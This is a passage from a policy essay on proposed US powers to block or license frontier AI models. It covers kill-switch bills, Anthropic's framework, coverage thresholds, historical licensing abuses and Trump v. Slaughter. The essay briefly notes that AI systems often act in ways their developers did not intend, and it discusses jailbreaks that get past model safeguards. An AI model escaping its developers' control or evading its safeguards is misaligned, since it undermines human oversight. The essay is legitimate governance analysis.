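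An order must be proportionate to the incident. A developer that defies one faces a fine of up to $20 million a day. The developer can ask a federal appeals court to review the order. It can also ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The bill sets no limit on how long an order lasts, so a Secretary could keep a model offline while bargaining over unrelated concessions.

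The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. Start-ups are exempt for now, but Homeland Security must update both definitions every year and may consider any factor it thinks relevant. The definition of loss of control is also broad. AI systems quite often do something their developers didn't intend, usually without much harm, and a Secretary who wanted to punish a critic could probably find an incident that fits the definition.

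After an incident, an order may also suspend accounts that the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the developer's terms of service. A hostile official could use this to control who may use a model and for what. The Secretary must report every order to Congress, which would at least make such abuse easier to notice.

### Approval before release

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a stronger power. In his June 2026 essay, he proposes regulating frontier models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If a model fell short of high safety standards, its release should be "blocked or reversed". In the example, the government could keep the model off the market until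 the developer repaired the safeguards, which none of the weaker options would reliably do.

Amodei doesn't explain what happens if the government neither approves nor blocks a model. If the developer had to wait for a decision, his proposal would amount to full licensing, and an official could stop a model by doing nothing.

A licence of this kind could be misused in all five ways. The body could refuse one to a competitor or a critic, and a developer earning nothing from a finished model would have good reason to offer concessions. To limit such misuse, Amodei would confine the body's power to the four risks, which would make it harder for the body to object to a model's opinions. He also asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His company would have to follow these rules, but it could also afford testing that a smaller competitor might not.

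He also concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. In 2023 and 2024 he thought the risks were still too unclear for binding rules and preferred disclosure. He now thinks the evidence is strong enough, mainly because of what Anthropic's Mythos model showed about hacking.

Ball and Ramakrishnan identified a weakness in the aircraft comparison a year earlier, using medicines as their example. A manufacturer usually can't make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory, but an AI model can become more dangerous after release if somebody discovers a new jailbreak or connects the model to new software. Fable 5 reportedly passed a government check before its release, and the government changed its mind within days. A regulator that approves models before release therefore also needs the power to withdraw approval later, which Amodei includes. Approval before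 release also comes too late to prevent theft or accidents inside the company, so he adds separate security requirements. Even then, an American agency could do little about a model that a foreign company releases abroad.

Congress was not close to adopting any of these powers in autumn 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill in September, but Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the Speaker of the House had signalled no action before the November election. Senator John Kennedy was preparing his own kill switch bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill or Hawley's.

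The Senate's September draft would let companies go to federal court if the government blocked a model, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Talks on the draft had stalled by the end of that month. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

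### The case that no safeguards are enough

Many critics of licensing think the choice between these powers matters less than it seems, because a weak power will grow into a strong one. The blog Chemical Facility Security News, in *Review* (2025), noted that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill gives the Department of Energy no regulatory oversight of developers, but predicted that the scheme was "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". MIRI, which supports the bill, calls it a first step and wants the permanent framework to lead to continuing government oversight. Since a critic and a supporter both expect the power to grow, it seems fair to judge the bill partly by what it would become.

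Another argument is that large AI developers could shape the rules in their own favour. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, in particular because the state can keep out new competitors. Licences are an obvious way to do this. Large AI developers have publicly asked for regulation, and they can afford far more lobbyists and technical experts than a start-up can.

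The history of the June executive order shows how much influence people in the industry can have. In May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing of an earlier version, then cancelled about three hours before the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote that this version, which already disclaimed any mandatory authority, could not survive "a few last-minute calls". Trump explained that he didn't want to endanger the country's lead over China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

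David Sacks, a technology investor who had recently left his White House post, then secured a 30-day limit on pre-release testing and kept the framework voluntary, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). This only partly supports Stigler, because the pressure weakened the rules and did not obviously shut anyone out. But a licensing body could be lenient with companies it knows and strict with everyone else.

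Critics also worry that a government can control a few licensed companies more easily than a large and open industry, because it can put pressure on, say, five chief executives who each need its approval for their next model. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-5.6 at the government's request fits this worry, but there was no licensing law at the time. Frontier AI is already concentrated because a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, though licensing could make that concentration permanent.

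Lehane argues that a public framework would reduce the concentration of power, because frontier companies now largely set their own rules. The framework would shift some power from the companies to government officials, whom these critics trust even less.

In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026), a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, is most concerned about politics. He expects that any agency that decides when a model is safe enough will become captured and politicised, and will punish companies the government dislikes. As an example, he accuses the Food and Drug Administration of ordering extra reviews of drugs for political reasons. He thinks the risk of retaliation is greater for AI because models produce speech.

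Safeguards can't completely remove this danger, because people have to enforce them and a determined government will try to influence those people. But the risk of abuse doesn't by itself show that the body shouldn't have this power. The same argument would apply equally to the FAA, which can also keep a company's product off the market, and few people want airliners to fly uncertified. The decision should depend on whether the likely abuse is worse than the harm the power prevents, and worse than what officials would do without it.

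### Whether the government would improvise anyway

Supporters of a statutory power reply that a government will find some way to stop a model it believes is dangerous, and that officials will use a power poorly suited to the task if Congress hasn't provided a better one. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu praised the AI Kill Switch Act for dealing with the problem "before a crisis forces the question".

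Londoño has come close to accepting this, which carries some weight because he dislikes licensing. In early June he called the executive order "a step in the right direction", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and welcomed its description of testing as voluntary. By mid-July, after the order against Anthropic, he called the arrangement a licensing system in disguise and "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". He still considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but he argues that an agency established by Congress would have to give public reasons, hear appeals and stay within its mandate. He now wants Congress to create a system limited to significant risks.

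The events of 2026 mostly support the reply. The president's disclaimer of mandatory licensing did not stop Commerce from imposing a licence requirement on Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation complained that by 26 June nobody, seemingly including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. Officials wrote a framework that summer but did not publish it. Without a licensing law, developers still faced licensing but had none of the protections that such a law might have given them.

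Still, this evidence comes from one administration over a few months. Another president might have asked Congress for a new power or accepted the risk. An improvised power also offers some protection against abuse, because it may be illegal, and the chance that a court will strike it down gives officials some reason to use it sparingly. A clear statute would make blocking a model more routine, and judges would probably be less willing to interfere. But this restraint did little good in June, when Anthropic switched off its models the same day and OpenAI held back its own without receiving an order.

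A more serious problem is that creating a new power leaves the government's existing powers in place. OpenAI's plan would have let CAISI examine Fable 5 and publish advice, but an alarmed Commerce Secretary would have had just as much reason to use export controls. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not have changed that. The AI Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't have applied, because a jailbreak found by outside researchers is not one of the four kinds of incident it covers. Only a power to block or withdraw a model for inadequate safeguards, as Amodei proposes, would have given the government a lawful procedure for dealing with the problem it said it had.

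The argument from improvisation therefore supports a real power to block. It does little to support the weaker bills, which would add new duties but leave officials just as tempted to improvise. Even a real power might not be enough, because an official who was in a hurry or preferred secrecy could still send a letter under export-control law. Neither the Hawley-Blumenthal bill nor the AI Kill Switch Act forbids this. To end the improvisation, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only lawful way to stop a model's release within the United States.

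## Writing the grounds on which a model may be refused

If Congress gives a body the power to block models, the law also has to set out which reasons justify blocking one. Two of the seven safeguards do this together. Capability-only grounds limit officials to considering a model's capabilities, and published criteria fix how officials measure them.

Restricting refusals to capability grounds is a weak protection unless the licensing body also publishes its criteria, because an official could reject a model for poor biological safeguards without ever having explained what good ones look like. Published criteria are also weak on their own, since the body could set a clear test of whether a model criticises the president. The government had neither protection in place when it acted against Anthropic in June 2026.

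### The clauses in Anthropic's framework

Anthropic proposed wording for such limits that same month. Its framework covers the same four risks as Amodei's essay, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. It does not cover the jobs a model might replace or the opinions a model expresses.

An agency would read the developer's published reports and the independent evaluator's review, and look for four violations:

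1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not disinterested or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from one of the four listed risks, "even taking active safeguards into account".

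Besides fines, the agency could seek a ban on further models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on a model already in use.

The optional "cabined discretion" clause would confine the agency to these violations. A second optional clause would require the agency to hold all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards. The agency could not favor or disadvantage a developer on grounds unrelated to the model's evaluation record or its capabilities in the four risk areas.

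The ban on advantages matters as much as the ban on disadvantages. An official who approves a friend's model without testing it would break the rule as clearly as one who blocks a critic's. In the example of the model due for release on 1 March, an agency that blocked it over its weak safeguards would also have to act against a rival's model with the same abilities and weakness. Commerce had no such duty in June, when Anthropic complained that less capable models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5.

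Anthropic would have to obey these rules itself, but it also stood to gain from a ban on refusing models on political grounds, because it was already in a dispute with the military when it published them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* also predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. But the equal-treatment clause would protect Anthropic's competitors too, including any that the agency's staff liked less than Anthropic. A bigger worry is that Anthropic offers both clauses as options legislators can choose from, so Congress could adopt the power to block models and leave out the limits.

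### Where discretion gets back in

The phrase "active safeguards" brings back a great deal of judgement. A frontier model may be capable of helping with an attack, and its safety then depends on classifiers and other measures meant to prevent this, none of which is perfect. Reasonable people could disagree about whether even the improved classifier for Fable 5 is good enough. The answer depends on how much harm the requests it misses could do and how quickly the developer would notice them. Anthropic gives no figure for what makes a risk "significant".

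Cabined discretion takes that judgement away from the agency, but the agency regains some of it through the second and third violations. An official who can't call a critic's model dangerous could still find that its evaluator was not "sufficiently" qualified or needed another month of access. Anthropic would let the agency review an evaluator's qualifications "qualitatively", so the official could accept a friendly developer's evaluator and reject a critic's, even if both had similar staff and experience. Licensing evaluators in advance, which Anthropic also suggests, would leave less room for such favouritism.

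Test results also depend on who runs the tests and how hard they try. Suppose each attempt to get round a model's safeguards has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working. A team that makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. With 1,000 attempts the chance rises to 63%, and with 10,000 success is almost certain. An agency could therefore test a friend's model for two days and a critic's model for two months, and truthfully report that only the critic's model failed.

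To prevent this, the published criteria would have to cover the testing as well as the pass mark. They would need to fix the number of attempts, the testers' tools and whether the testers may use a version of the model without its safeguards. Some unfairness would remain because a brilliant tester will find things that an average one misses.

A listed risk can also cover speech. Four of the five risk domains in ARI's blueprint broadly match Anthropic's list, though ARI adds chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats to biological ones. The fifth is harmful manipulation. ARI wants all its standards to rest on what a model can do and how its developer operates. Running a foreign influence campaign is a real capability, but it consists largely of writing persuasive text, which any good model can do. A developer has to control which persuasive texts the model will write, because it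 can't reduce the ability itself the way it might remove knowledge about viruses. The regulator therefore ends up judging political content.

Anthropic avoids the problem by leaving manipulation out, but therefore offers nothing against influence campaigns. Congress could instead define the risk by conduct, such as running thousands of fake accounts, and forbid the licensing body from considering the opinions those accounts express. Even then, an official might be more alarmed by fake accounts that supported the other party.

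Anthropic expects that its list of four risks may need adjusting. ARI would let the government add new domains, but regulators could never summarily remove one that Congress had written into the statute. This would stop a careless administration from removing biological weapons from the list, but a hostile one could still add "social instability". A safer rule would require Congress to approve additions, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does for changes to the systems it covers, though the list would then grow more slowly than the dangers.

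### Which developers the rules cover

An official can refuse a model only if the law covers its developer. Anthropic and ARI both combine a computing threshold with a financial one, but their thresholds would cover different companies. The two developers below are invented.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Annual AI revenue | $700 million | $60 million |
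| Annual AI research and development | $600 million | $300 million |
| Annual spending on training | $150 million | $120 million |
| Covered by Anthropic's thresholds | Yes | No |
| Covered by ARI's thresholds | No | Yes |

Developer A has an established business and a fairly small model. Anthropic's thresholds cover it because it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP and earns more than $500 million. ARI's thresholds don't cover it, however much it spends on training, because its model used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developer B is a well-funded start-up with a large model and few customers. It meets both of ARI's thresholds, but its revenue and research budget are too small to meet Anthropic's.

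Both exclusions have drawbacks. Anthropic's thresholds would exclude B even if B had the more dangerous model, while ARI's would exclude A even if A had found a way to get the same abilities from a quarter of the computing. The choice also affects competition. If A sells to the same customers as Anthropic, Anthropic's thresholds would subject A to the same rules as Anthropic, while ARI's would exempt it.

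Fixed numbers make it hard to single out a company, but they go out of date. ARI calls computing power an imperfect proxy for capability because better algorithms may let smaller training runs match today's frontier models. It proposes that the regulator review the threshold on a fixed cycle. Anthropic wants a review at least once a year, with advice from industry, academia, government and civil society.

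With so few companies near the frontier, a small change to a threshold can amount to a decision about one of them. If the regulator halved ARI's threshold to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would newly cover developer A and perhaps nobody else. The regulator could have a good technical reason for the change, or it could be punishing A because its chief executive annoyed the president. The July version of the FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because officials can't lower its thresholds, but it would miss a dangerous model that someone trained cheaply.

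Both organisations would eventually like to define coverage by what a model can do. That fits the danger better, but a model must be tested before anyone knows whether it is covered. The June executive order already works this way, using a classified test that developers cannot run themselves. A capability threshold would need a public test. Otherwise, the licensing body could favour some developers when deciding which models are covered, before those developers had even applied.

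### Precise rules and broad standards

A precise rule might require a model to refuse 99% of the questions in a fixed set about making biological weapons. The developer can check whether its model meets the rule, and an official has little to bargain over. But the developer can also train the model to pass that particular test, and the test may miss a jailbreak that someone invents a month later. A broad standard might instead require "adequate" protection against biological misuse. This covers the new jailbreak, but it also lets an official find one company's protection adequate and another's inadequate without having to explain the difference well.

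Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, describe a spectrum from high-level principles to specific rules, and each safety requirement can sit at a different point on it. They recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers follow them, and urgently building the regulator's expertise. The requirements should probably become more precise as knowledge improves.

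Schuett and colleagues base this on seven assumptions. The risks are poorly understood and change quickly, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to improve them but don't have the public's interests at heart. Regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's practices are adequate, and frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the regulator wants. They accept that anyone who doubts these assumptions might prefer more rules.

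None of the seven deals with an official who wants to help a friend or hurt a critic. If officials can act on such motives, the last assumption looks doubtful. A large developer can probably cope with not knowing exactly what an honest regulator will ask for. Planning around a hostile regulator who may never be satisfied is much harder, and a start-up may run out of money while it tries.

A law could set broad principles for developers' duties and specific rules for refusing a model. For example, a developer would have to manage biological risk responsibly, and officials could criticise it publicly or demand improvements if it didn't. But they could keep a model off the market only if it failed a test that they had published before the developer applied. When they updated the test, the new version would apply to everyone from the same date, except for applications already under review.

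A harmful model could pass an outdated test. ARI addresses this by pairing standards that the government revises on a fixed cycle with an emergency power for threats the standards don't yet cover. This seems a reasonable compromise, as long as officials rarely use the power. If they declared an emergency for every release they disliked, they would in effect be applying the broad standard again.

### Bank charters in New York

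The best evidence on replacing discretion with a rule comes from nineteenth-century banking. Before 1838, every new bank in New York needed its own act of the state legislature, and from 1804 the state prohibited banking without one. Legislators said they granted charters according to the needs of business, but *Opening Access* (Bodenhorn, 2017) shows that they also used them to reward their allies. The Federalists and the rival Republicans each chartered banks for their own side when they had a majority.

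The Merchants Bank, founded by a group of Federalists, applied for a charter in 1804. The Republican legislature turned it down, and a Republican politician of the period later wrote that it did so because of party, not because of any harm to the public. The bank's backers then promised some legislators as many as 50 shares each and offered to buy the shares back at $20 to $25 above face value, and the bank got its charter.

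Reformers tried to fix this with a stricter procedure, and from 1821 the state constitution required a two-thirds vote for each charter. Bodenhorn thinks this was likely to have the opposite effect, because an applicant now had more legislators to persuade or pay. The reform left the grounds for granting a charter as vague as before.

By the 1830s Martin Van Buren's Democratic faction had replaced individual bribes with organised patronage. Commissioners chosen by the legislature distributed the shares in each new bank. They had discretion to pick owners of wealth, character and good standing, but in practice good standing meant loyalty to the faction. When the Oneida Bank opened in 1836, its 4,000 shares went to 632 people. The county's six state legislators, who had all voted for the charter, got ten shares each. Many of the smaller recipients quickly sold at a profit to party men who wanted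 control, and within three months only 226 shareholders remained.

The commissioners kept to the limit of 25 shares per person, but they arranged for loyal followers to apply for shares and then sell them. The limit did little good because the commissioners could still choose who received shares. Pennsylvania gave every subscriber one share and divided the rest in proportion to what each had asked for, so its commissioners could not use shares as favours. Bodenhorn (2021), in *The Political Distribution of Economic Privilege in Van Buren's New York*, finds that the faction also manipulated insurance charters for its own benefit.

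New York's free banking law of 1838 ended the legislature's power to choose who could open a bank. Anyone with the minimum capital could open one, and could issue banknotes by depositing approved bonds or mortgages with a state official. The state gained 13 banks in the 1820s, 108 in the 1840s and 248 in the 1850s. The share of founding directors who served in the state assembly at some point in their lives also fell, from more than a third in the 1790s to less than an eighth two decades after the law. The law doesn't deserve all the credit, because the economy was growing and the long-run decline in politician-bankers had begun earlier, although Van Buren's faction reversed it for a time.

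*Free Banking and Bank Entry in Nineteenth-Century New York* (Bodenhorn 2004) better isolates the effect of the law by comparing New York counties with counties of similar size and growth in Massachusetts, where policy barely changed. Bodenhorn estimates that a New York county would gain about a fifth as many new banks as its Massachusetts equivalent in the 1830s, and 1.2 to 1.5 times as many in the 1850s.

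The rule also had drawbacks. Bank capital per person grew by about $6 less in a typical New York county in the 1850s than in a similar Massachusetts one. Bodenhorn attributes this to the bond requirement tying up bankers' money at low returns. In 1849, outside New York City and Albany, free banks lent $1.18 for every dollar of capital, while the surviving chartered banks lent $1.80. Free banking also brought periods of more frequent bank failures, in which people holding a failed bank's notes sometimes lost heavily. A rule can therefore stop favouritism and still be bad. An AI test that is open to every developer but costs $50 million would be fair in a similarly limited sense.

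Massachusetts stopped treating bank charters as party rewards even though it didn't pass such a law. After 1812 its two parties seem to have reached an unspoken understanding that charters would depend more on an applicant's qualifications and a town's need for credit. The state also taxed bank capital, so it gained revenue by approving more banks. Broad discretion can evidently work if both parties show restraint and the government benefits from approving applications. But a legislature can't write that restraint into law, and an AI agency would probably get more blame for a dangerous approval than thanks for a safe one.

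### Broadcast licences and the public interest

American broadcasters must serve the "public interest" to keep their licences, which is a very broad standard. The phrase has allowed political pressure as well as the slow capture by industry that Wheeler described. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, argues that broadcasters owe the public something in return for free use of airwaves worth billions of dollars, according to *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC* (Noveck, 2026). Asked what they owe, Carr listed avoiding "news distortions", hoaxes and an "invidious form of DEI discrimination", meaning discrimination through diversity programmes. Newsday reported that he did not elaborate.

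TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* describes FCC investigations of stations owned by ABC, CBS and NBC over claims that their coverage of President Trump was biased. In April 2026, shortly after a joke by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel infuriated the president, the FCC ordered eight ABC stations to apply for renewal early. Their renewals were not due to begin until at least 2028 (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). The Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group, found that the FCC had not demanded an early renewal in more than five decades.

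In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, the FCC chairman attributed the review to an investigation, officially unrelated to jokes, into whether the stations' owners had discriminated by race, gender or other protected characteristics. Discrimination is a legitimate subject for investigation, and a law listing permitted grounds for reviewing a licence might well include it.

ABC replied that the agency had singled out its stations because the administration disliked their programmes, and it sued in August. CBS News' *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review* reports that a lawyer for ABC told the court the network had to wait with its "head on a guillotine". Although the FCC had not refused anything, a broadcaster waiting for its decision has an obvious reason to drop a comedian.

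On 25 November, federal judge Loren AliKhan temporarily blocked the review because ABC would probably be able to show retaliation for protected speech. "This is not a close case," she wrote, according to Kunzelman and Bedayn in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*. The FCC called the decision wrong on the facts and the law, and the lawsuit continues.

If the judge is right, the agency used a legitimate ground as a pretext for a forbidden one. The signs of pretext were all outside the official reason. The president had demanded Kimmel's dismissal, the order came soon after the joke, and the agency was using a power it had not used for half a century. An AI body limited to four listed risks could similarly open a cybersecurity review of a critic's model the week after the critic gave an interview, and the file would contain only documents about cybersecurity.

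The FCC could choose both when and why to review a licence, and its choice of timing caused much of the harm. An AI law could reduce this danger by limiting when officials may reopen an approval. It might allow them to do so only on a fixed schedule for all developers, after a reported incident, or when someone finds a jailbreak that meets a published test. A hostile official could still wait for one of these events and overreact to it, but could no longer start a review at any time.

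Written grounds for refusal also apply only to formal decisions. AliKhan refused ABC's request for a wider order against formal or informal threats because the network had not specified what the future threats might be. Commander reported that Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, called the agency a "paper tiger" whose threats collapse when broadcasters resist. Disney, ABC's parent company, can afford to test that claim, but a start-up with one model and eight months of cash may choose to comply with an informal threat.

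### Nvidia's export licences

Nvidia's dealings with the Commerce Department show that limits on refusal don't necessarily limit what officials can charge for approval. In April 2025 the government, citing national security, told the company it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, although Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier export limits. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

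A payment can't make a chip less useful to the Chinese military, so taking 15% of the revenue from H20 sales did not reduce any danger the chip posed. If the chip was safe, the government had no security reason to withhold the licence. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which may be a good reason to approve them but doesn't justify charging for approval.

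The payment also seemed to conflict with existing law. The Export Control Reform Act, which Lutnick later used against Anthropic, forbids officials to charge a fee for considering a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Still, Nvidia had little reason to object, since 85% of its Chinese revenue was better than none. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25%. The next month the administration imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they passed through the United States on the way to China.

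An AI law therefore needs to list permitted conditions as well as grounds for refusal. It could let the body impose only conditions, such as stronger security or more testing, that reduce one of the listed risks, and forbid it to accept money, shares or investment promises. Anthropic's equal-treatment clause partly addresses such payments, because a developer that paid for approval would gain an advantage unrelated to its test results. But the clause doesn't mention payments, and it would do little if every developer paid the same percentage.

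### China's registration of generative AI

China has published criteria for AI models, and many of them concern the models' output. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power.

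A February 2024 technical document set numerical thresholds for these broad standards. A developer must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops developers from complying by making a model refuse to discuss China at all.

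The system is workable for companies. By the end of 2024 the authorities had registered 302 services, including some from start-ups. Chinese developers could read the pass marks in advance, unlike American developers facing the secret framework of August 2026. Officials still had discretion because they ran their own tests and did not always make clear why a model had failed.

But the system is also designed to censor, since violations of core socialist values come first among the 31 risks. Publishing the criteria makes the censorship more predictable and perhaps more thorough, because developers can train their models to meet them. Anyone who wants to keep an American body away from political speech therefore has to limit the grounds on which it can refuse a model. If harmful manipulation is one of those grounds, the body will need its own test questions and standard for acceptable answers,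 and someone will have to decide whether a model that writes a persuasive essay against the president's tariffs passes.

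## Deciding who controls the agency

Even if Congress carefully lists the grounds for refusing a license, an official who could lose her job for approving a model from one of the president's critics has a reason to find fault with its safeguards. Congress used to address this by creating independent agencies, whose heads the president could not dismiss at will. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* almost entirely ended that option for agencies with real power over private companies.

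### What makes an agency independent

Gilardi (2005) treats legal independence as a matter of degree, depending on the status of an agency's head and board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and the extent of its powers. On that measure, utility regulators were on average about twice as independent as regulators in social fields (usually areas such as food and medicines). An AI safety agency would have more in common with the social regulators.

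Five features have traditionally protected American agencies from presidential pressure. Suppose a president wants the licensing body to block a critic's model. If its members serve fixed, staggered terms, earlier presidents will have chosen some of them. If the law allows dismissal only for neglect or misconduct, the president can't threaten to fire them for refusing. If they come from different parties, at least one is likely to object in public. If the agency has its own income, the president can't easily punish it through the budget. And if the law forbids outsiders to direct individual cases, the president would break the rules just by calling the agency about the model.

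Most of these safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. Justice Sotomayor, who dissented in *Slaughter*, pointed out that a president who can dismiss members at will can evade a party-balance rule by firing everyone from the other party, and can end a long fixed term early.

### A new commission or the Commerce Department

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a paper by ControlAI, which campaigns for controls on superintelligence, proposes an agency outside the Commerce Department with power to license frontier developers. Several commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the agency and serve staggered terms. Neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one, and the president would choose the chair. Fees from the companies could fund the agency.

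ControlAI's outline doesn't mention protection from dismissal. It is modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose statute has no such protection either. Justice Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that this had generally made no difference to the SEC's independence, because everyone behaved as if the protection existed. Because ControlAI's design doesn't call for this protection, it is still lawful, but it relied on a custom that presidents no longer have much reason to follow.

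Several other proposals would give the job to the Commerce Department. OpenAI would leave testing with CAISI, which is part of Commerce, and the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Commerce already employs the testers, and a single secretary can act faster than a commission. ControlAI accepts that Congress might reasonably keep the body in Commerce or put it in the Energy or Homeland Security departments. It advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal rules about Americans would make it hard for them to deal with American companies.

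The Commerce Department also promotes American business. Congress tried to avoid combining promotion with safety regulation in nuclear power, where it created a separate safety regulator in 1975 and later gave the promotion of nuclear technology to the Energy Department. A Commerce Secretary can also bargain over many more subjects than the chair of an AI commission could. For example, the official reviewing a developer's model might also control the export licences of the company that supplies its chips.

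### What the court decided in Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The statute allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these, and told one of the commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

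Franklin Roosevelt had done much the same in 1933 to William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who opposed him. Humphrey died soon afterwards and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It described the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", so its commissioners did not exercise any of the president's executive power. Congress relied on that decision to create dozens of agencies.

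In *Slaughter* the court overruled it six to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who can't carry out the laws alone. In his view, the officials who help are using the president's power, so the president must answer for what they do, and he can do that only if he can dismiss them. Roberts found support in the debates of 1789, when the First Congress set up the first departments and recognised the president's power to remove their heads. He classed the FTC's work as executive because the agency writes binding rules, investigates companies and decides cases against them, and sues on behalf of the United States.

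In dissent, Sotomayor replied that the Constitution doesn't mention removal, and that Congress and presidents had long agreed to insulate some decisions, including those on nuclear energy, from party politics.

Roberts did not discuss AI, but his reasoning seems to apply directly to a licensing body. He wrote that an agency carrying out a congressional mandate against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". A licensing body would write binding standards, judge whether developers had met them and penalise those that released models without meeting them. A drafter can therefore no longer promise that commissioners will keep their jobs if they refuse a president's request.

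The more power Congress gives the body, the less independent of the president it can be, so a weaker body might still have some independence. Roberts accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and distinguished the power to sue from powers of "an investigative and informative nature". If Congress set up an office that examined models and reported its findings to legislators, it could perhaps protect the director from dismissal. But the office could not block anything, and its authority to compel a developer to hand over a model would be doubtful.

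Congress could also get an agency it didn't intend. In earlier cases the court struck out the protection from dismissal and left the rest of the statute in force. Paul Weiss, a law firm, notes that the court did not decide whether to do the same with the FTC's statute. If a new AI law included the old protection and judges removed only that clause, the president would control a licensing power that Congress had agreed to only because the agency would be independent of him. Congress could guard against this by writing into the law that the agency's power to refuse models ends if a court strikes down the protection.

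### Why the Federal Reserve is different

In August 2025, five months after dismissing Slaughter, the president tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. It was the first such attempt in the central bank's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided on the same day as *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues.

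Governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". Roberts, again writing for the majority, held that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. He also rejected the government's view that almost any reason counts as cause. The question is whether the alleged misconduct shows that a governor is unfit or the president simply wants someone "more congenial".

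The majority upheld this protection because of the Federal Reserve's historical predecessors. In 1791, the First Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered to private stockholders. When Congress chartered a second bank in 1816, the president appointed only five of its 25 directors. Roberts concluded that the founding generation wanted to keep monetary policy free of political interference, and that the Federal Reserve continues their arrangement.

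*Cook* depended more on history than on importance, and an AI agency has no eighteenth-century predecessor. That weakens the arguments its supporters could make, that frontier models matter as much as money or that political control would damage confidence in the agency's decisions. Nuclear safety is important too, and Sotomayor listed the nuclear regulator among the agencies likely to lose their independence. *Cook* is more useful as a drafting model. If a court ever allowed AI commissioners protection from removal, Congress would want to specify the notice, the evidence and the kind of misconduct required.

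### Presidential control as accountability

Roberts presented presidential control as a benefit to the public. When officials use power badly, he wrote, people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". The Pacific Legal Foundation, which supported the president's side in court, likewise treats the power to remove officials as a condition of accountability in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*. Voters don't elect AI commissioners, so if five commissioners with secure jobs approved a model that helped to cause an epidemic, voters would have no direct way to punish them.

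Roberts also doubted that independent agencies escape politics. Officials who don't depend on the president often become more dependent on Congress. The chair of a committee that controls an AI agency's budget might come from a state where a large developer has its headquarters.

This argument works well for conspicuous failures but much less well for favouritism. A year-long delay in answering a start-up's application is unlikely to decide a presidential election, and voters can't blame a president for a decision they don't know about. Presidents in their second term also don't face re-election.

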